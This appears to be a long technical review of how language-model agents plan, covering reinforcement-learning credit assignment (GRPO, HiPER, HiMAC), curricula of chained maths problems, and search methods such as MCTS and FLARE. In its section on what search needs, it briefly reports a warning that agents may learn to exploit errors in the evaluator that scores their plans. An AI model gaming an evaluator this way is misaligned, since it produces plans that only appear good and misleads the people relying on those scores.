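The most direct approach is to train a model to predict good plans from task descriptions. Good plans are hard to find because records of successful runs usually contain the agent's actions but not the subgoals behind them. Tan and colleagues trained their planner, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on the best of the plans that GPT-4o derived from known solutions.

The selection seems to have mattered. Plans that GPT-4o wrote without seeing a solution made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worse at household tasks, but plans from the trained Llama model raised Qwen's success rate from 72% to 85%.

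Most of the benefit came from imitation. Another Llama model, which carried out the tasks, succeeded 25% of the time with no plan and 49% with plans from a planner trained only by imitation. Training the planner further to prefer the better of two plans raised success to 54%, but this stage achieved almost nothing without imitation first.

Lu and colleagues used a language model only once, before training. It used 50 example runs of TextCraft to write a Python program that splits any successful run into subgoals. Their small manager and employee networks learned to imitate the split runs, then improved through reinforcement learning. The finished system won 56% of games, compared with 52% for ADaPT running on GPT-3.5, and took 3 seconds per game instead of 164. The speed is more impressive than the four-point gain because GPT-3.5 was an old model by then.

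Imitation may give a model too little practice at choosing the first subgoal, just as models failed to learn the first step on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs. A plan may also suit one executor but not another. When Tan and colleagues selected the training plans using the same Qwen model that would later carry out the plans, its average score on science experiments rose from 0.46 to 0.59, but its success rate on household tasks fell from 85% to 75%.

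### How a reward reaches the individual steps

A common reinforcement learning method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *HiMAC*, give the formula for each run's *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

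*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where *R*ᵢ is the run's reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes the steps of a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose eight agents try to build the village hall's booking website, and only one produces a working site. That agent gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful agent has an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others has −0.38.

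Training gives every step in a run the same number. If the successful agent wasted an hour redesigning a logo, training encourages the redesign as strongly as the decision to store local times. If another agent wrote an excellent calendar but stored the times in UTC, training discourages the calendar too. These errors partly cancel out over many groups, because useful steps occur more often in successful runs. But a longer run has more irrelevant steps, so it takes more runs to find out which steps mattered.

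GRPO also gets no training signal from a group in which every run fails, because all the rewards equal the mean and every advantage is zero. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that eight runs include a success is 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%. Long tasks can easily produce success rates this low, since an agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step task in about 1.2% of attempts.

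Shorter goals help a great deal. The same agent completes a four-step subgoal 41% of the time, so 98.5% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. Researchers can use this by starting with short tasks and lengthening them, by rewarding progress along the way, or by training the choice of subgoals separately from the actions.

### Rewarding correct answers to reasoning problems

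Mathematics problems suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the final answer. Training on reasoning problems may also improve planning. Corrêa and colleagues think this training probably explains GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4.1 on classical planning tasks.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, looked for signs that a hierarchy develops without anyone designing it. They tracked eight models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, some of which also process images, during GRPO training on mathematics and similar problems. They divided the models' reasoning into planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", and execution, which was everything else. To find the planning phrases, they took sequences of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped them by meaning and kept the groups that appeared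 in the most solutions.

Training often had two overlapping phases. First, the models quickly became more certain about execution, such as arithmetic and substituting values. Then they used a wider variety of planning phrases, and their answers grew longer and more accurate. The first phase was short or absent in some stronger models, presumably because they could already calculate reliably. GPT-4o sorted the models' failures by cause, and planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors.

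This suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning changes how a model organises its reasoning, but it is weak evidence that the model learns to set subgoals. A phrase like "let's try a different approach" marks a change of direction, but the new direction may be no better. Longer answers also have room for more varied phrases, so variety and accuracy could rise together without one causing the other.

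Wang, Xu and colleagues then changed the training so that planning phrases get 20% more credit than other text in a successful run and 20% less blame in an unsuccessful one, a method they call HICRA. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.7% before training, 60.0% after GRPO and 65.1% after HICRA. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better with HICRA than with GRPO on four of six tests and slightly worse on the other two.

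HICRA pushes the model towards planning phrases whether or not the run succeeded. Some of the extra variety in these phrases may therefore come directly from the bonus rather than from better exploration. The higher scores are more useful evidence, at least for the Qwen models.

### Chains of short tasks

Long problems with checkable answers are scarce, but they can be built from short ones. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined primary-school maths problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next. In one chain, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which makes $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times as much, and after counting her savings and gifts she still needs $5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter James writes to each of two friends twice a week, so he writes 1,040 pages a year. The model gets a reward only if the last answer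 is right.

Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it managed only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues explain the shortfall with a second factor. In their model, the chance *s*ⱼ that everything is correct after *j* problems is

*s*ⱼ = *p* × σⱼ × *s*ⱼ₋₁

where *p* is the chance of solving a single problem and σⱼ (not a standard deviation here) is the chance of handling the extra demands at that point in the chain, such as keeping track of earlier results. The unusual numbers that come out of earlier answers may also make later problems harder than the originals.

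The researchers trained the model on single problems, then on chains of two, three, four and five. They compared this *curriculum* with three other ways to use the same computation. The table shows the percentage of chains that each version solved.

| Problems in chain | Before training | Single problems only | Random mix of lengths | Chains of five only | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
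| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 12.7 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 2.0 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

The curriculum improved performance on long chains much more than on single problems. The formula, applied to the two-problem chains, gives a rise in σ₂ from about 0.51 to 0.79, while *p* rose only from 0.83 to 0.86. Training on single problems alone left σ₂ at 0.49. Better performance on short tasks therefore did not carry over to long ones in this case, although Sinha and colleagues' compounding formula implies that it should.

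Training only on chains of five problems gave the model few successes to learn from, while training on shorter chains first makes each later stage easier to learn. If all the five-problem chains were equally hard, 25% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success at the start. After training on chains of up to four, the model solved 9.2% of the five-problem chains, and under the same assumption 54% of groups would contain at least one success.

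Motwani and colleagues also prove a general version of this result. If training starts with full-length chains, the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the chain's length, but with a curriculum it grows only in proportion to the length. To complete a chain of 100 problems half the time, a model must get each problem right about 99.3% of the time, and errors that rare take more attempts to observe. The proof assumes that each position in the chain requires its own skill and that the model does not forget earlier skills.

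Rewarding every correct link gives a similar advantage in their analysis. But someone has to check each link, and a reward for partial progress can encourage a mistake. A reward for passing the village hall's first tests, for example, would have reinforced the decision to store times in UTC.

The chains also leave out an important part of planning, choosing subgoals, because the prompt lists the problems in order. The model mostly practises carrying out a given plan without losing track.

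### Rewarding completed agent tasks

When an agent acts in an environment, its choices affect what it sees next. Two common training environments are ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that matches a description. Training in either can reward the agent for finishing the task, regardless of the steps it took.

In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on both tests, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each state, and judges actions against those estimates. GRPO uses the group's average instead. GiGPO starts from GRPO but also compares the actions that different runs took in the same state, so two steps in one run can get different credit. The table gives success rates in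 percent. The HiMAC figures come from Jin and colleagues, and the rest from Peng and colleagues.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.3 | 14.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiMAC | 89.9 | 92.1 | 83.4 | 84.1 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

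Even a single reward at the end greatly improved the results. But planning probably improved less than the scores suggest, because the starting scores were low for this model. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 14% on ALFWorld here, 31% with a ReAct prompt in the tests by Jin and colleagues, and 72% with a ReAct prompt in those by Tan and colleagues. Differences between the set-ups, such as the prompts, could have affected the scores. Since the model scored 72% in one set-up without training, it can evidently do many of the tasks already, and much of what it learns in training may be how to use the environment.

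Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary methods struggle most when a task has several dependent parts. With GRPO, the smaller model completed 77% of tasks that involved putting away one object and 56% of those that involved two. However, it completed 86% of tasks that involved heating an object before putting it away, which also take several stages. The 86% figure varied a lot between training runs, but the number of stages is not the only difficulty.

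### HiPER: separate credit for subgoals and actions

HiPER makes the subgoals explicit so that training can judge them. At every turn, a single model writes three things in order:

1. a decision to keep the current subgoal or switch to a new one;
2. the subgoal, which it copies if it decided to keep it and writes afresh if it decided to switch;
3. an action that serves the subgoal.

In HiPER, the agent chooses its own subgoals, and the environment still rewards only the final result. The critic has two outputs. One estimates the value of a state where the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and the other estimates the value of continuing with the current one.

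Suppose an agent has to clean a cup and put it in the cabinet. It finds a cup, puts it away dirty by mistake, then takes it out, cleans it and puts it back. In the simplest version of the calculation, the credit for a subgoal is how much the estimated chance of success has changed by the time the agent switches to the next subgoal, with no discounting. The estimates here are invented.

| Subgoal | Estimate before | Estimate after | Credit |
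|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cup | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Put the cup in the cabinet | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Clean the cup | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Put the clean cup in the cabinet | 0.8 | 1 (task complete) | +0.2 |

GRPO would have encouraged all four subgoals equally because the run succeeded, whereas HiPER discourages the second. HiPER's full formula also adds later changes in value, with decreasing weights, so a subgoal gets some credit for what it makes possible later.

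Actions get credit in the same way, from changes in value while the agent pursues a subgoal. Credit for the last action before the agent switches subgoals depends on the value of the state where the next subgoal begins, so an action that completes its subgoal but leaves the agent badly placed for the next one loses credit.

The credit for switching builds on the rule of Sutton and colleagues, that an agent should abandon an option when choosing afresh has a higher value than continuing. HiPER turns the difference between the two values into a training signal:

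credit for the decision = (*q* − β) × (value of choosing afresh − value of continuing)

Here *q* is 1 if the agent switched and 0 if it did not, and β is the probability the model had given to switching. If choosing afresh is worth 0.7, continuing is worth 0.5 and β is 0.2, then the agent earns +0.16 for switching and −0.04 for keeping the subgoal.

All this depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic wrongly scores putting a dirty cup in the cabinet as progress, training will reward the mistake. Peng and colleagues prove that their method gives correct updates on average if the critic is perfect and the calculation takes full account of later rewards. Under similar assumptions, the credit it assigns to actions is also no noisier than in ordinary training with a critic.

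An *ablation*, an experiment that removes or adds one part of a system at a time, measured how much the separate credit contributes on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without any training, asking for the three-part output lowered the model's success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%. With PPO training, the model reached 81.3% using the three-part output, compared with 68.2% using the ordinary ReAct format. Adding HiPER's separate credit raised success to 95.3%. PPO is the fairest baseline because HiPER extends it, and in this comparison about half of the 27-point gain came from the format and half from the way HiPER assigns credit.

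The format raised GiGPO from 86.7% to 91.1% but left GRPO at about 70%. HiPER's advantage over GiGPO with the same format is therefore only about four points, which is small given how much the results varied across three training runs.

HiPER also learned faster than PPO and GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while the other two took about 140. Early in training, the agent changed its subgoal more and more often. Later it settled into keeping each one for several turns, although the reward did not specify how long a subgoal should last.

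### HiMAC: training the planner and the executor in turns

HiMAC needs no critic. The model first writes a complete list of subgoals, then carries them out one at a time, writing a marker to signal that each is finished. Unlike HiPER, which can choose a new subgoal at any turn, HiMAC keeps to its original list. If the model doesn't finish a subgoal within a step limit, the run ends with a penalty.

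Each round of training has two phases:

- In the planning phase, the model writes several plans for the same task and tries each one once. The group-relative formula compares the results, and training changes only how the model writes plans.
- In the execution phase, the model takes the most successful of these plans and carries it out several times. The formula compares these runs, and training changes only how the model chooses actions.

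All the runs in the execution phase follow the same plan, so differences between them must come from the actions or from chance. In the planning phase, each plan gets a single run, so a good plan may fail because of a poor action. Jin and colleagues reduce this problem, but don't eliminate it, by having the model always pick its most likely action.

Updating the planner and executor in turns is meant to keep the planner from adapting to an executor that is changing at the same time. This separates them only partly, because they share a network and an update to one can affect the other, but it still seems to help. When Jin and colleagues updated both roles together, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 92.1% to 85.3% on ALFWorld and from 84.1% to 74.8% on WebShop. Ordinary GRPO without a separate plan scored 77.6% and 66.1%.

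Other parts mattered less. Giving every subgoal a fixed number of steps, instead of letting the model decide when the subgoal was finished, lowered scores by about four points on each test. Training the executor on a random plan rather than the best one lowered scores by two to three points, which is within the variation between training runs.

HiMAC's clearest success was on WebShop with the smaller model, where it beat GiGPO by 16 points. On ALFWorld with the larger model, its lead of about one point could easily be chance. Jin and colleagues also tested it on a version of Sokoban in which the model sees an image of the puzzle. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 90.6% of the puzzles after training with HiMAC, compared with 82.9% after GRPO.

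The results do not show whether fixed or revised plans are better. HiPER did better on ALFWorld and HiMAC did better on WebShop with the smaller model, but the two systems differ in many other ways. Scores for the same method also vary between papers. PPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 68% on ALFWorld in one paper and 54% in the other, so a gap of a few points between HiPER and HiMAC is weak evidence that either is better.

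Researchers have applied the same idea to conversation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a method called ArCHer that estimates the value of whole messages and uses those estimates to train how the model chooses individual tokens. A message corresponds roughly to a subgoal, and its tokens to actions.

### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar and longer tasks?

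Some gains carry over to new tasks of the same kind. Tan and colleagues tested their planner on household tasks that differed from those in training. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 89% of the time with the planner's plans and 75% of the time without a plan. On unfamiliar science experiments, the Qwen model's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.44 with the plans.

Training on chained maths problems provides better evidence of transfer to other kinds of task. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on propositional logic puzzles from 22.9% to 47.1%, while training on single maths problems lowered it to 12.4%. With chained training, the model's score also rose from 15.0% to 22.5% at finding the largest island on a map, and from 35.0% to 37.9% on questions about long documents. Its scores on geometry and on a simulation called the Game of Life fell by about one point.

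On the 2024 AIME, the model's score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about one and a half correct answers out of 30 to about three. It scored 6.9% when trained on single problems, so the chains seem to have helped, but the model was still very weak at competition mathematics.

The training also helped with chains longer than any the model had practised. The trained model solved more chains of six to eight problems than the original did, even when Motwani and colleagues allowed 128 attempts at each. They take this as evidence that the model learned something new, since otherwise the original should have caught up with enough attempts. But the gain shrank as the chains got longer, from about six percentage points on chains of five, the longest in training, to about two on chains of eight.

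HiPER and HiMAC have no comparable tests. Both systems were trained and evaluated on the same families of tasks, and Jin and colleagues leave the transfer of plans between domains to future work. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 83.4% on WebShop, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model that was only prompted, scored 38.6%. A small model can clearly become very good at one environment, but it would be very unlikely to beat Claude at organising a software project.

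The tasks are also short. WebShop and Sokoban runs in HiMAC's tests lasted at most 15 steps, while the software runs that Rahman and colleagues examined averaged 28 steps, and many useful projects need thousands. Separating subgoals from actions should in theory matter more in longer tasks, where credit must be divided among more steps, but these experiments are too short to confirm that.

Training directly on jobs that last for days would be expensive. Suppose each attempt takes an agent two days and succeeds 1% of the time. A group of eight attempts uses 16 days of agent time, and only about one group in 13 would contain a success, so on average it would take more than 200 days of agent time to give GRPO any training signal. Agents can work in parallel, but a developer would still pay for all of that time. Intermediate rewards or a curriculum could reduce the cost considerably if someone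 can divide the job into parts and tell whether each part has gone well.

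## When does explicit search over possible futures help?

Explicit search happens during a task, unlike training, which prepares a planner beforehand. The program generates several possible futures and compares them before committing to an action. Search has made chess programs far stronger because they can predict exactly what position each move will produce. Language models have gained less consistently from search, and they gain little when nothing can reliably judge the futures they propose.

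### How the best-looking step can lose

The myopic tenant loaded the boxes nearest the door and then had no room for the wardrobe. Suppose he scores each possible first step out of 10 by how much progress it seems to make. The last column shows how well the day turns out.

```
                                  looks   what follows                 result
start ─┬─ load the nearest boxes    8     wardrobe no longer fits        2
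       ├─ load the kitchen chairs   7     wardrobe no longer fits        2
       └─ take the wardrobe apart   3     everything fits in one trip    9
```

If the tenant always takes the step that looks best, he loads the boxes first and has to make a second trip. *Beam search* keeps several partial plans and discards those with the lowest scores so far. If it keeps only two, it keeps the plans that start with loading the boxes or the chairs and discards the one that starts with taking the wardrobe apart, which is the only first step that avoids a second trip. If the tenant looks one step further ahead, he sees the results of each choice and takes the wardrobe apart first.

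Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of this in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. A problem can contain enough attractive bad options to fill a beam of any width. Looking ahead a fixed number of steps can also fail if the consequences always come later than that. In their worst case, an agent that looks *k* steps ahead in a task of *H* steps misses (*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1) rewards, rounded down. An agent that looks three steps ahead in a 21-step task would miss five.

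The proofs cover scores that don't account for what happens later. If the tenant's scores had predicted the final result, taking the wardrobe apart would have scored 9, and he could have chosen the highest-scoring step each time without search. Search can therefore make up for a poor value estimate, but may be unnecessary when the estimate is good enough.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Few problems are small enough for a program to examine every future. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) spends a limited number of simulations on the futures that seem most worth examining. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, describe its four stages:

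1. *Selection*: starting from the present state, the program follows branches it has already built, favouring those with good results or few visits.
2. *Expansion*: it adds a new state at the end of the path.
3. *Simulation*: it estimates how things would turn out from there, for example by playing the game to the end.
4. *Backpropagation*: it updates the average result and the visit count of every branch on the path.

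The program repeats these stages many times before it acts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, uses a neural network to estimate the value of a new position instead of playing the game out. The network also gives each legal move a probability, which directs the search towards plausible moves.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain that selection favours moves with a high value, a high probability and few visits. The usual formula picks the move *a* with the largest

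Q(*s*, *a*) + *c* × P(*s*, *a*) × √N(*s*) / (1 + N(*s*, *a*))

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, N(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(*s*) is the total for all moves in the position. The number *c* sets how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1, the search has made 100 visits, and values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

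| Move | Average value | Probability | Visits | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.5 × 10 / 81 = 0.06 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.3 × 10 / 16 = 0.19 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.2 × 10 / 6 = 0.33 | 0.53 |

AlphaZero selects B, although A has the better average, because it has examined B much less. Suppose the new position it reaches through B looks nearly lost, with a value of −0.9. B's average then drops to 0.45 and its total to 0.63, so the next simulation goes to A. When the simulations run out, AlphaZero chooses its move according to the visit counts.

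### Chess with and without search

In 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The result shows that a search guided by a good network can win while examining far fewer positions. It does not show how much of AlphaZero's strength came from the search and how much from the network, and the two programs ran on very different hardware.

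*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) makes that separation. In its tournament, AlphaZero's network had an Elo rating of 1777 when it played its top-ranked move without search, and 2470 with 400 simulations per move. With that gap, the version with search would be expected to score about 98% against the version without. The network of Leela Chess Zero, which uses the same method, rose from 2292 to 2858 with search.

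Later networks became very strong without any search. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a DeepMind network with 270 million parameters reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) claims that a newer Leela network is also at grandmaster level, but the only match it reports is a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100, well below a grandmaster.

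The two top engines, Stockfish and Leela, still use search. In April 2026, they were rated 3652 and 3444 on a list for computer programs, whose ratings are not comparable with those on Lichess. "Without search" also needs qualification, because Leela's networks learned from games in which the program did search, and Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside one of them. AlphaZero's network similarly learned to predict the moves that its own search preferred, which made the next search better. Much of the computation that searchless networks save during a game was therefore done in training.

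### Trees of thoughts and actions

Researchers soon tried search with language models. In Tree of Thoughts (2023), a node is a partly solved problem and a branch is one step of reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from numbers such as 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model proposes several first steps, then rates the numbers left after each one as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Subtracting 4 from 10 leaves 6, 9 and 13, which is promising because 13 − 9 = 4 and 4 × 6 = 24. Multiplying 10 by 13 leaves 4, 9 and 130, which cannot make 24.

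Tree of Thoughts is a kind of scaffold because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the algorithm that decides which branch to extend is outside the model. The algorithm can work through the tree level by level or follow one branch to its end before trying another. The model still proposes and judges the steps, so a model that overlooks 13 − 9 = 4 may reject the right branch.

Two later systems, Reasoning via Planning (RAP) and Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), used MCTS. In RAP, the language model also predicts the state that each step would lead to. LATS takes feedback from the environment and has the model reflect on its attempts. Wang, Wu and colleagues collected scores for a set of difficult factual questions, of which Tree of Thoughts answered 64% correctly, RAP 68% and LATS 70%. Other groups gave agents a separately trained value function. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning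 LLMs* (2026) cites work by Koh and colleagues on *best-first search*, which always extends the most promising branch found so far.

### "Why Reasoning Fails to Plan"

Wang, Wu and colleagues compared ways of looking ahead while keeping everything else the same. In their main tests, an agent answered questions by following links in a knowledge graph, a network of facts. For example, to find where a film's director was born, the agent goes from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. Each graph contained a route to the right answer, so a failure meant the agent had chosen badly.

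One agent took the best-scoring link at each step. Another used beam search, keeping up to eight partial routes, and a third simulated two steps ahead. The paper's own method, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). At each decision, a language model proposes up to eight links, FLARE runs 16 simulations of up to three steps, and the language model scores whole routes by comparing them. FLARE then takes only the first step and searches again.

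The table shows average results in percent. The accuracy figures are averaged across four language models and two agent frameworks. CWQ, WebQSP and GrailQA are the three question sets. A "trap" is a first step that scores well but leads away from the answer.

| Strategy | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
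| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8 | 29.7 |

FLARE added 11 to 12 points to the simplest strategy on every set. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model using FLARE beat GPT-4o, which chose one step at a time, in five of six comparisons and came within 0.1 points of it in the other. The first decision mattered most. The strategies did equally well when the researchers forced every agent to start correctly, and all of them failed when they forced every agent into a trap.

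The trap rates are less informative than they look. Traps must score well on the local measure that the first two strategies use, so those strategies were bound to choose many of them. Beam search also chose more traps than the simplest strategy, yet it answered more questions correctly.

The paper's title claims more than its experiments show. A model that writes a long chain of thought can consider the second link before it chooses the first, but Wang, Wu and colleagues treat step-by-step reasoning as equivalent to taking the step with the best local score. The main tests used models from the Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o generation, and most questions needed no more than four links. The agents also knew exactly where each link led, whereas agents working on a website or in an office rarely know exactly what an action will lead to.

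A smaller test used ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. Success rose from 61.3% with a plain ReAct loop to 77.8% with FLARE. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, a difference from FLARE of less than one task in 200. This suggests that training can achieve about as much as search, at least where the developer has the resources to train for the environment.

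### Dividing the work between a model and a program

A language model can supply everyday knowledge, such as what a sofa is or why a tenant must return his keys, and a classical planner can search through millions of states without losing track of them. One way to combine the two is to have the model translate a problem into PDDL and let the planner solve it. In SokoBench, the model often misread the map, so the planner solved the wrong problem. Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) note in *GenePlan* that such systems often need an expert to check the translation.

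Kambhampati, who doubted that language models could plan on their own, proposed LLM-Modulo, a loop in which the model writes a complete plan and a separate verifier checks it. If the plan fails, the verifier returns the errors and the model tries again, until a plan passes or the budget runs out. For a PDDL problem, the verifier can be an exact program such as VAL, so every plan that passes is valid.

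That guarantee does not cover finding a plan. If each proposal had an independent 20% chance of being valid, 15 rounds would produce a valid plan 96% of the time, but at a 1% chance the figure falls to 14%. Useful feedback should raise these figures, while repeating the same error will lower them. The verifier also needs explicit rules, and nobody has written them down for a task like organising a village fair.

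A model can also write a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, for a classical planner to use. For the tenant's move, the heuristic might count the boxes still in Leeds. This is a fairly safe way to use a model's knowledge, because a bad heuristic can make the search too slow to be useful but can't produce an invalid plan. The planner still applies the rules at every step.

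GenePlan has GPT-4o write the whole planner. It keeps a small population of Python programs, each meant to solve any problem in one domain. GPT-4o repeatedly combines and changes the better programs, and a validator checks the plans they produce on five to ten practice problems. Programs that find shorter plans survive, and after ten generations the best one becomes the planner for that domain.

Murray and colleagues tested the evolved programs on 30 new problems in each of eight domains. Each plan's score was the length of the shortest plan any method found for that problem, divided by the plan's own length, and failures scored zero. GenePlan averaged 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the classical planner LAMA with 30 minutes per problem and 0.64 for programs that GPT-4o wrote without the evolutionary process. The evolved programs took half a second per problem on average, and producing one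 cost $1.82.

Evolving a program took about 11 minutes, so GenePlan saves time only when the program is reused. In a trading domain where LAMA was slow, GenePlan saved time from the second problem onwards, but in a simple hiking domain it needed 355 problems to make up the time spent on evolution.

Much of the improvement came from the evaluator. When Murray and colleagues gave every program the same score, so that better ones had no advantage, the average fell to 0.56. Meaningful names mattered even more. With generic names such as "action1", no program solved any problem. Newer models might write better programs from the structure alone. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did only slightly worse when Corrêa and colleagues scrambled the names in their planning tests.

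GenePlan also failed on Sokoban, where no simple rule avoids every bad push. The model tried to write its own search algorithm, which solved none of the puzzles, while the classical planner solved most of them. Programs like GenePlan's suit domains with a general procedure, such as delivering parcels one at a time, but domains without one still require search.

### What search needs in order to pay

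Search needs accurate predictions. A chess program can compute the next position exactly from the rules, but a language model has to predict what a customer will reply or what a web page will show. Errors in these predictions compound over an imagined future, just as mistakes do over a real run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes how a world model that isn't constrained by the real rules drifts from what actually happens.

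Searching again after every action limits the damage from wrong predictions, because each real result replaces a predicted one. On ALFWorld, a tree search that committed to its whole plan succeeded in 73.5% of tasks, about four percentage points less than FLARE, which searches again after each action.

Search also needs an evaluator to tell good futures from bad ones, and even a fairly accurate evaluator can approve mostly bad plans when good ones are rare. Suppose one proposed plan in 20 would work and the evaluator judges 90% of plans correctly, good and bad alike. Only 32% of the plans it approves will work. If it judges 99% correctly, the figure rises to 84%. Searching longer can make the problem worse, because each extra future is another chance to find one that the evaluator wrongly approves. Wang, Wu and colleagues warn that agents may learn to exploit such errors.

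The agent must also be able to try actions without lasting consequences. A programming agent can try three designs in separate copies of a project, run the tests on each and delete two of them. When an action can't be undone, such as the tenant handing back his keys, the agent has to simulate it instead, which again requires accurate predictions.

Finally, search helps only if there is enough compute to run the simulations. AlphaZero could practically run 400 simulations per move because its network had only 27.6 million parameters. An agent that ran FLARE's 16 simulations at every step of a 28-step software task would simulate 448 futures, each with several calls to a much larger model. FLARE limits how many actions the model proposes, which reduced its token use from 61,000 to 21,000 with about the same accuracy.

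### Different words for the same idea

A search over text can count two wordings of the same idea as separate options. Chess doesn't have this problem, because different moves lead to different positions. Zhang and colleagues give an example from a mathematics problem in which branches A and B use the same substitution and reach the same quadratic equation, while branch C takes another approach. The search had visited A eight times and B and C once each, so it treated B and C as equally unexplored, even though B repeated A's approach.

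Many language-model searches use an exploration bonus close to √(ln(*N* + 1) / *n*), where *N* is the total number of visits to all branches and *n* is the number to a single branch. With ten visits in total, A would get a bonus of 0.55 and B would get 1.55, although B contains nothing new. Zhang and colleagues prove that if every bad idea has *m* equivalent versions, counting visits to each version separately eventually requires *m* times as much exploration as sharing one count among them.

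This kind of repetition seems to be common. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) ran beam search on general-knowledge questions and found that most branches had text that was more than 95% similar. But a search that merges similar branches too aggressively can run out of paths to explore. This happened to a method tested in *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila and Maurya, 2026), and it could not benefit from a larger budget.

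Zhang and colleagues replaced the visit counts with a measure of how familiar an idea is. Each time the model produces some reasoning, the system attaches random labels of +1 or −1 to the model's internal state, and a small added network learns to predict them. The network can learn the labels exactly if a state has occurred once, but after 100 occurrences the labels mostly cancel out and the best prediction is close to zero. For a state that has occurred *n* times, the average square of the prediction is about 1/*n*, so the system can use it to estimate *n*, and similar states share that estimate.

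Their results also show how much ordinary MCTS adds to small language models. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with tool use, on five mathematics competitions and seven question sets that require looking up information.

| Model | Task | Without tree search | With MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, after reinforcement learning | Mathematics | 21.6 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning | Mathematics | 52.0 | 59.7 |
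| Qwen3-4B, before reinforcement learning | Mathematics | 30.5 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after reinforcement learning | Looking up facts | 43.7 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, after reinforcement learning | Looking up facts | 42.2 | 42.7 |

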